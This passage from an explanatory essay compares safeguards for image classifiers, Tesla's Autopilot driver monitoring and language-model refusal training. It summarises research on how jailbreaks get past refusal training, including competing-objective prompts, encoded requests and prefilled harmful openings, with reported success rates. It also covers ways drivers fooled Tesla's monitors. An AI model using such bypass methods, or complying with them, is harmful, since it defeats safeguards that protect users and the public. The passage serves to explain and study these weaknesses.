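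The result of such a test depends on who attacks, as it did with Anderson's tiger teams, and people who have spent months building a defence are badly suited to imagining how it fails. Researchers have since applied the same standard to the defences of language models.

### Training on the attacks

Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the results for two of the nine defences, both of which used adversarial training. In this method, the developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. At each step, a program searches for the change, within a fixed limit, that causes the largest error on a picture, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The stronger of the two classifiers kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

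Adversarial training builds safety into the classifier, because it affects which patterns the classifier learns to use. It requires a lot of computation, since every training step includes an attack, and a developer who already has a finished classifier must train it again. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

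Combining adversarial training with another defence could make a classifier less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only 30 percent accuracy under the new attack, less than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding's developers had trained their classifier against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

Adversarial training also makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with the most accurate ordinary classifiers and with ordinary versions of the same network designs. Where an exact match for the design existed, the robust classifiers were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test.

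The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in that comparison labels 93.6 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28 percent under attack at the same limit of 8 levels, up from 47 percent in 2018. When nobody is attacking, it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5 percent. Adversarial training does not explain that whole difference, because the two networks also have different designs.

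Results are weaker on the larger photographs of ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested a set of robust classifiers on 1,000 of these photographs, with changes of up to 4 levels. One of the better classifiers, from 2024, scored 79.1 percent on unaltered photographs and 53.1 percent under attack.

### An added control with a proof

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to mask it. The method's protection does not depend on whether anyone has yet found the right attack.

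Others had proposed the method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it gives. The most common label stays the same for every possible change with a Euclidean size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the certified radius, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
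- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, or roughly how much it typically changes each value.
- p_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, A.
- p_B is the probability that it gives a noisy copy the second most common label, B.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28.

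Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10 percent "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Within this limit, an attacker could change 1,000 colour values by up to about 5 levels each, and the answer would still be "cat".

The proof works by finding the classifier that an attack would affect most. When the attacker changes a picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ. Of all the classifiers that label 90 percent of the original cloud "cat", the worst affected has a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog" at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the share of "cat" labels falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change. A change of 0.3 reduces the share from 90 to about 75 percent. The share reaches 50 percent only at a change of 0.64,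 so "cat" keeps its majority under any smaller change. Every other classifier does at least as well, so even an adaptive attack cannot succeed with a change smaller than 0.64.

The guarantee is slow to compute because it depends on p_A, the probability of the most common label under noise, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues instead estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph. Each certificate had up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The method gives no answer when no label is clearly ahead among the noisy copies.

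The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. At a radius of 0.5, the method gave a correct and certified label for 49 percent of ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy without an attack was 67 percent. With enough noise to certify a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 percent.

### Wrapping a finished classifier

The proof holds for any classifier, so in principle anyone can add randomized smoothing to a finished one. But an ordinary classifier, trained without noisy pictures, labels them badly, which makes p_A low and the radius tiny or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy pictures from the start.

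In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an unmodified classifier. With smoothing alone, an ordinary ImageNet classifier gave certified correct labels for 4 percent of photographs at a radius of 0.5. Adding the denoiser raised this to 33 percent, or 31 percent without access to the classifier's weights. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52 percent. They also added the denoiser to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using only the labels that the services returned.

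Two years later, an added defence outperformed the specially trained classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a publicly available classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. They retrained neither, and the method took fewer than 15 lines of code. It gave certified correct labels for 71 percent of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. Accuracy without an attack was about 83 percent, down from 88.6 percent for the classifier alone.

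Part of this gain came from a stronger classifier and more training data, and the advantage disappeared at a radius of 3. It is still the clearest success for a control added to image classifiers. The proof turns the problem of resisting attackers into one of removing random noise, which other researchers were already solving for other purposes, so the wrapper can improve whenever image generators do.

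### What the proof leaves out

The certificate covers only changes of limited Euclidean size. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on a stop sign changes many colour values by a large amount and falls far outside the radius, although researchers have since adapted the method to some rotations and similar changes. Many invisible changes are also too large. For example, changing every colour value in a typical ImageNet picture by one level, which nobody would notice, moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example above.

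The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, it can certify "dog". An attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to make the vote so close that the system gives no answer, which in a car could matter as much as a wrong answer.

Researchers are still improving the method. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues tailored the noise removal to each picture and improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Cleaned-up pictures still differ from the photographs the classifier learned from, a problem that *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks, but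 notes that each certificate still typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies.

*LipNeXt* (2026) instead builds the guarantee into the network by limiting how much its output can change when its input changes. This makes the guarantee certain rather than highly probable, and avoids the thousands of copies. The method now works for networks with a billion weights, but it requires a new network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviewed all these approaches and found none that offers a proof, protects in practice and works at the scale of current systems.

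### Did the weakness come with the skill?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on patterns that help them get the right answer. Many researchers had treated this vulnerability as a fault that they could fix without affecting anything else. The paper defines a feature as anything measurable in a picture, such as how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it is still useful after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. The paper claims that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. People cannot see these features, but a classifier learns them because developers train it only to be accurate.

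"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a classifier trained on pictures whose labels nearly all looked wrong to a person. The researchers took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it invisibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and filed it under "cat" in the new training set. The classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 63.3 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent by guessing, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about the classes the pictures were filed under.

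This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since two classifiers that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar invisible patterns. And it would explain why defences reduce accuracy. Adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on these patterns, and the noise in randomized smoothing probably hides them. A classifier with a filter in front of it still relies on them.

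Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the altered pictures might also contain faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features, which would explain part of the result. In one version of the experiment, such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a stricter version, in which they gave all the dogs one wrong label, all the cats another, and so on. Relying on visible features would then have led the classifier to wrong answers, yet it still reached 43.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Leakage therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

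In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that are errors in one network. They do not transfer to other classifiers, and a new classifier learns nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such errors exist, so their explanation does not cover every adversarial example. They reply that a classifier will remain vulnerable as long as useful but fragile features exist and nothing discourages it from using them.

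Researchers also disagree about whether the invisible patterns belong to the objects in the pictures at all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that they may be artefacts, which predict the label without being real properties of a cat or a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. If so, the weakness comes partly from the usual method of training on labelled pictures, and a different method might avoid it.

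The loss of accuracy from training for robustness may not be permanent. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple artificial task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but becomes so only if its developers train it for robustness. People also recognise photographs very well without relying on invisible patterns. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* concludes that a classifier can resist adversarial attacks and still not sort pictures as people do.

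## Driver monitoring added to Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers a Tesla within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla released the steering feature in October 2015 and spent the following years strengthening its checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Many drivers came to trust a system that usually worked, though most were not trying to fool it, unlike the attackers who searched for inputs that would fool image classifiers.

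### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps to a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which follows the lane markings. Tesla intended Autosteer mainly for highways that vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver is responsible for the car's movement throughout and must keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road. Engineers call this Level 2 automation.

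The driver's main job is therefore to wait for a rare failure, which people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing more of the jumps. A driver using Autopilot may go much longer without having to do anything, and each uneventful trip makes the next one seem safer. Improving the automation can make the problem worse, because the driver has less to do but still has to react within seconds when something goes wrong.

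Autopilot also discouraged drivers from adjusting the steering themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, compared it with other companies' systems in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In the rival cars it tested, a driver could adjust the steering by hand and the lane-keeping would pause, then resume by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustment and then switched Autosteer off, which gave drivers who wanted to keep using it a reason to leave the steering alone.

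### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

The first check detected whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If the driver applied none for a certain time, the car displayed a warning and then sounded an alarm. In 2016 Tesla changed the system so that drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could not use Autosteer again until they had parked.

A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, describes a driver who seemed to be dozing with both hands in place, and reports that sellers offered devices online to cheat the sensor. The main problem, however, was inattention among drivers who complied. According to Fortune (2022), NHTSA found that many drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the collision. Video, where available, showed that they should have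 seen the emergency vehicles in their path an average of eight seconds before impact.

In May 2021 Tesla began using a camera above the rear-view mirror to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. This was a better measure, and Teslarati reports that it worked well in some tests, especially when drivers looked at their phones. But some older Teslas had no cabin camera, and a software update cannot install one. Some drivers told NBC News that they could defeat the camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses, according to the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

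It was also unclear how much the camera changed the warnings. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in August 2022 NHTSA asked Tesla how the camera affected the type and timing of warnings. The agency also asked for the evidence behind how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning.

### What investigators found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was at first thought to have been in use. It set aside 489, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or there was too little information. The other 467 fell into three groups.

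| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car slid out of its lane, for example on a wet road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without realising, and the car left the road |

The frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of inattention. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 it was at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 miles per hour to travel about 150 metres. In a review of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA notes that the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, so the sensors could work as Tesla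 intended and still miss inattention.

The accidental overrides had a different cause. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The hands-on check may have contributed, since it required drivers to keep a little force on the wheel, and too much force cancelled Autosteer. NHTSA did not test that possibility and blamed driver disengagement combined with Autopilot's design.

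Better monitoring would probably have helped least with the loss-of-grip crashes, because the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it began to slide. Blocking Autosteer on slippery roads would have addressed these crashes more directly.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Tesla paired weak driver monitoring with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. NHTSA considered the misuse foreseeable and called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. Other companies had chosen differently, so the weakness was partly Tesla's choice.

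The investigation explains how these drivers crashed, but it cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because it leaves out the cases where a driver took over in time. The crash data is also incomplete. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag.

### The 2023 recall

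In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars it had on US roads. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation. The recall was a free software update that owners could install without visiting a garage. The update had reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

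NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes:

- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- It demanded more attention near traffic lights and similar controls on ordinary roads.
- Warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y became larger and moved higher on the screen.
- Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns for inattention, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera.
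- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, an accidental override also cancelled the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.

The one-week suspension gave drivers a new reason to respond to warnings, but Tesla could impose it only for inattention that the sensors detected. The update did not change Autopilot's abilities. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* states that the update did not disable Autosteer, and drivers could still use the feature on roads Tesla had not designed it for.

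### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened another the same day into whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. All three kinds of accident still happened after the update, but about 1.8 million cars had it by then, so 20 crashes cannot show whether it had made such accidents rarer.

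With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers could find no difference in when the old and new software began issuing warnings. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and a driver could change it even while driving. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring that followed activation. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

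Much better evidence probably exists. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and for the number of warnings and suspensions. Those figures would allow a comparison of crash rates before and after the update. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first reply, so no public version is available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

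The inquiry was still active in late May 2026, more than two years after it began, according to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2026). In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was still asking NHTSA how effective it thought the camera monitoring was.

By then Tesla had stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada, apparently because of a dispute about advertising. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the name misled customers, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence there for 30 days. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla ended Autopilot on new US cars in January. Existing owners kept it, and it remained standard on new cars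 in Europe, according to AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026). The ruling therefore did not improve monitoring in the two million cars Tesla had recalled.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has consistently argued that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for an attentive driver who is ready to take over (Insurance Journal, 2024). That argument has not always succeeded in court. In 2025, Tesla lost a $243 million verdict over a Florida crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman, and it has appealed.

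Tesla also argues that its systems prevent crashes. In July 2025 its finance chief described a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) as ten times safer. FSD, Tesla's more capable system, can change lanes and obey traffic signals, but it still needs a driver's supervision.

Tesla calculated the figure by dividing the distance its cars travelled between crashes while using FSD or Autopilot by the distance for US vehicles in general. But for its own cars it counted only crashes that set off an airbag, while for other vehicles it counted every crash that needed a tow truck, including many milder ones. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both, the advantage fell from about ten times to about three.

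Other differences remain, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more safety equipment. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when traffic becomes difficult. Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Tesla's figures therefore omit a collision that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over. Two senators add in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

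In November 2025 Tesla revised its method to cover only FSD, and it now claims that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver. Carrier Management reports that the new figure still compares crashes in which airbags deployed with crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the system together, so it could not separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the steering, the brakes or the driver.

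### When the product encourages inattention

FSD leaves the driver with even less to do than Autopilot does. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). A few dozen videos from a fleet of millions are little evidence of how common this is, but they show that a driver can fall asleep without the monitoring immediately stopping the car.

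Some of Tesla's decisions worked against the monitoring. In 2025 its cars began showing drowsy drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which recommended a system that needs an alert driver. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while driving and called this "the killer app". Tesla still did not allow it six months later, but anyone who heard the remark had reason to regard the warnings as a formality.

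Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 Tesla also softened its alert for reduced FSD performance, changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime, and that NHTSA has demanded every study behind the decision. The agency is separately examining whether 3.2 million cars with FSD can detect when fog or glare has impaired their cameras and warn the driver in time. It has identified nine incidents, one of them fatal.

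These problems suggest that an added control fails when it does not fit the way people use the system. Leveson argues that safety belongs to the whole system, which here includes the driver as well as the car. Tesla's sensors checked that drivers had their hands on the wheel and, later, their eyes on the road, while the automated steering, the Autopilot name and the marketing all gave drivers reasons to do less.

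Adding the monitoring late explains only part of this. It is why some cars had no camera, but Tesla kept designing new cars and software for years after the first crashes, and it could have made it easier for drivers to steer alongside Autopilot or restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 11 US metropolitan areas, avoids the problem because its taxis have no driver, but its software must handle the situations that Tesla leaves to the driver.

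## Training language models to refuse harmful requests

Refusal training changes the same weights that hold a language model's knowledge, so the safeguard and the ability it limits are in the same network. Tesla, by contrast, put its driver checks in sensors separate from the steering software.

### How human ratings change a model

Refusal training grew largely out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

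The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which taught it to reply to an instruction instead of continuing the text.

The next step was to train a reward model, a second, smaller network that predicts what people will like. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The reward model learned to give each answer a number, called a reward, so that the gap between two rewards matches the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, while a gap of 3 means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, so people would choose the higher-scoring answer 95 percent of the time. The contractors agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learned a blend of conflicting opinions.

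In the last step, the model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model that trains against it for too long finds answers that score well but read badly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had after the first step. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

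r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

- r(x, y) is the reward.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it.
- β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm measures the distance between the two models, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

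The later training took little computation compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work that a computer doing a million billion calculations per second completes in a day. Training on the example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, these two runs used less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining, though the company also had to pay the contractors. A company that could improve its product this much with so little extra computation had little reason to redesign pretraining.

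When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it to put helpfulness first and had not taught it to refuse. They noted that the same method could teach refusal if raters ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, and developers soon used it that way.

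### How much of a harmful answer survives

The penalty for moving away from the starting model has a consequence that a small example makes clear. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to some request 20 percent of the time and a safe answer the other 80 percent. The safe answer earns 3 more units of reward, and β = 1. The ideal trained model, the one that gets the highest possible value from the formula above, multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 3:

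- harmful answer: 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2
- safe answer: 0.8 × e³ ≈ 0.8 × 20.09 ≈ 16.07
- harmful share: 0.2 / (0.2 + 16.07) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percent

The ideal model keeps this remainder because removing it would increase the penalty more than the reward. At 1.2 percent, the average reward is 2.963 and the penalty is 0.174, for a net of 2.789. At zero, the reward rises to 3, but the penalty rises to 0.223, for a net of 2.777.

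This proves that if the starting model gives an answer any probability at all, the ideal trained model does too, as long as β is above zero and the rewards are finite, but that probability may be too small to matter. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, the same gap of 3 units multiplies the odds in favour of the safe answer by e¹⁵⁰, a number with 66 digits, so nobody would ever see the harmful answer.

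Real training also does not reach the ideal result, and the calculation covers only one request, whose answers the reward model has judged correctly. If a user words the request differently, the starting probabilities change, and the reward model may misjudge the answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies the best result any training algorithm could reach, but it too takes the reward and the starting model as fixed.

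### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They score each sentence for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then describe the model, before it receives any prompt, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

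P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The badly behaved part has some weight, so α is greater than zero.
- It stays bad. After any prompt whatsoever, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However much text P₋ has written, its next sentence is still more typical of P₋ than of P₊, by an average of more than d in the logarithm of the probabilities. (The paper writes β for d, but it has nothing to do with the β in the reward formula.)

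Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

In the proof, each sentence that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the odds that the text comes from P₋, and the model continues the text accordingly. On average, such a sentence multiplies these odds by at least e^d.

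Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and d is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, d is 10 and ε is 0.1, the badly behaved part has a weight of only about two in a billion, yet the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add less than one sentence. A chat version of Llama 2 lost its agreeable manner after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

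However, the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any model can be split into two parts mathematically, but nobody has shown that real models contain a part that stays bad after every possible prompt. The experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins for the two parts, and they tested traits such as agreeableness, not knowledge of weapons. If developers trained a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, the second assumption might fail. The theorem also proves only that a prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it, and it covers only a model running without a filter. The reward calculation does not establish the first assumption either, because its 1.2 percent is the chance of one answer to one request, not the weight of a whole part of the model.

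Wolf and colleagues found that the value of d was about five times higher for a chat model than for a model without chat training. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered two explanations for why particular jailbreaks work, both based on how developers train models. A theorem about all prompts does not explain these individual cases.

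Researchers call one weakness of refusal training "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the first two goals. The training to follow instructions, which made InstructGPT more toxic when users asked for toxic text, then works against the training to refuse.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a harmful request in a form that never appeared in its refusal examples, and answer it as it would any other request.

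Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks designed to get around the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests and labelled the answers by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3 percent of the requests and Claude with none. The most effective attack on GPT-4 worked for 94 percent of the requests, and the most effective attack on Claude worked for 84 percent. At least one attack worked for every request. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96 percent with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

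Control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22 percent of requests when an added instruction conflicted with refusing, but to only 6 percent when a similar instruction did not. A second type of instruction succeeded on 25 percent of requests, and its reversed version succeeded on none.

The evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. When the researchers encoded their requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 percent of them, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read them, gave harmful answers to 3 percent. GPT-4 had learned to read encoded requests without learning to reliably refuse the harmful ones.

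Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on such attacks, but some other attacks still succeeded. Many defences for image classifiers failed in the same way, stopping few attacks beyond those their developers had anticipated.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem by themselves, because the competing objectives are part of what training maximises and safety training must cover every new skill. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot block an encoded message that it cannot decode. Their evidence is indirect because they could not examine the internal workings of either model, and they did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

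### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a more specific weakness in open-weight models, which researchers can examine directly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they report that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model writes.

Meta's Llama 2 chat model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96 percent of 330 harmful requests. Forcing the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a refusal reduced harmful answers from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent with the most effective opening. The base model could already continue a refusal because it had trained on ordinary text, so safety training only had to teach the model to start one.

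Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42 percent of cases. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57 percent. They also measured how much the chat model differed from its base model at each position in a harmful answer, and found a much greater difference at the first few tokens than later.

Training can make harmful answers rare by changing only the probability of their first token. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training reduces the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001, harmful answers become 500 times rarer, even if the second doesn't change.

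Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with instructions for a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has harmful text to penalise later in the answer.

Qi and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning the chat model on 256 artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after, as judged by GPT-4.

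| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised wording | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Deepening the training helped against attacks that the new examples did not imitate, which is good evidence that shallow training caused much of the weakness. But optimised wording still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so the first few words cannot fully explain the weakness. The deeper training also did not withstand deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples.

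Later work has been more encouraging. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of a model's training examples, which suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly over the length of an answer as the standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer continues, although they are clear only at certain marker tokens. A model may therefore still recognise the harm after its refusal has failed. In such cases, training created only a shallow link between recognising harm and stopping.

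### One direction for refusal

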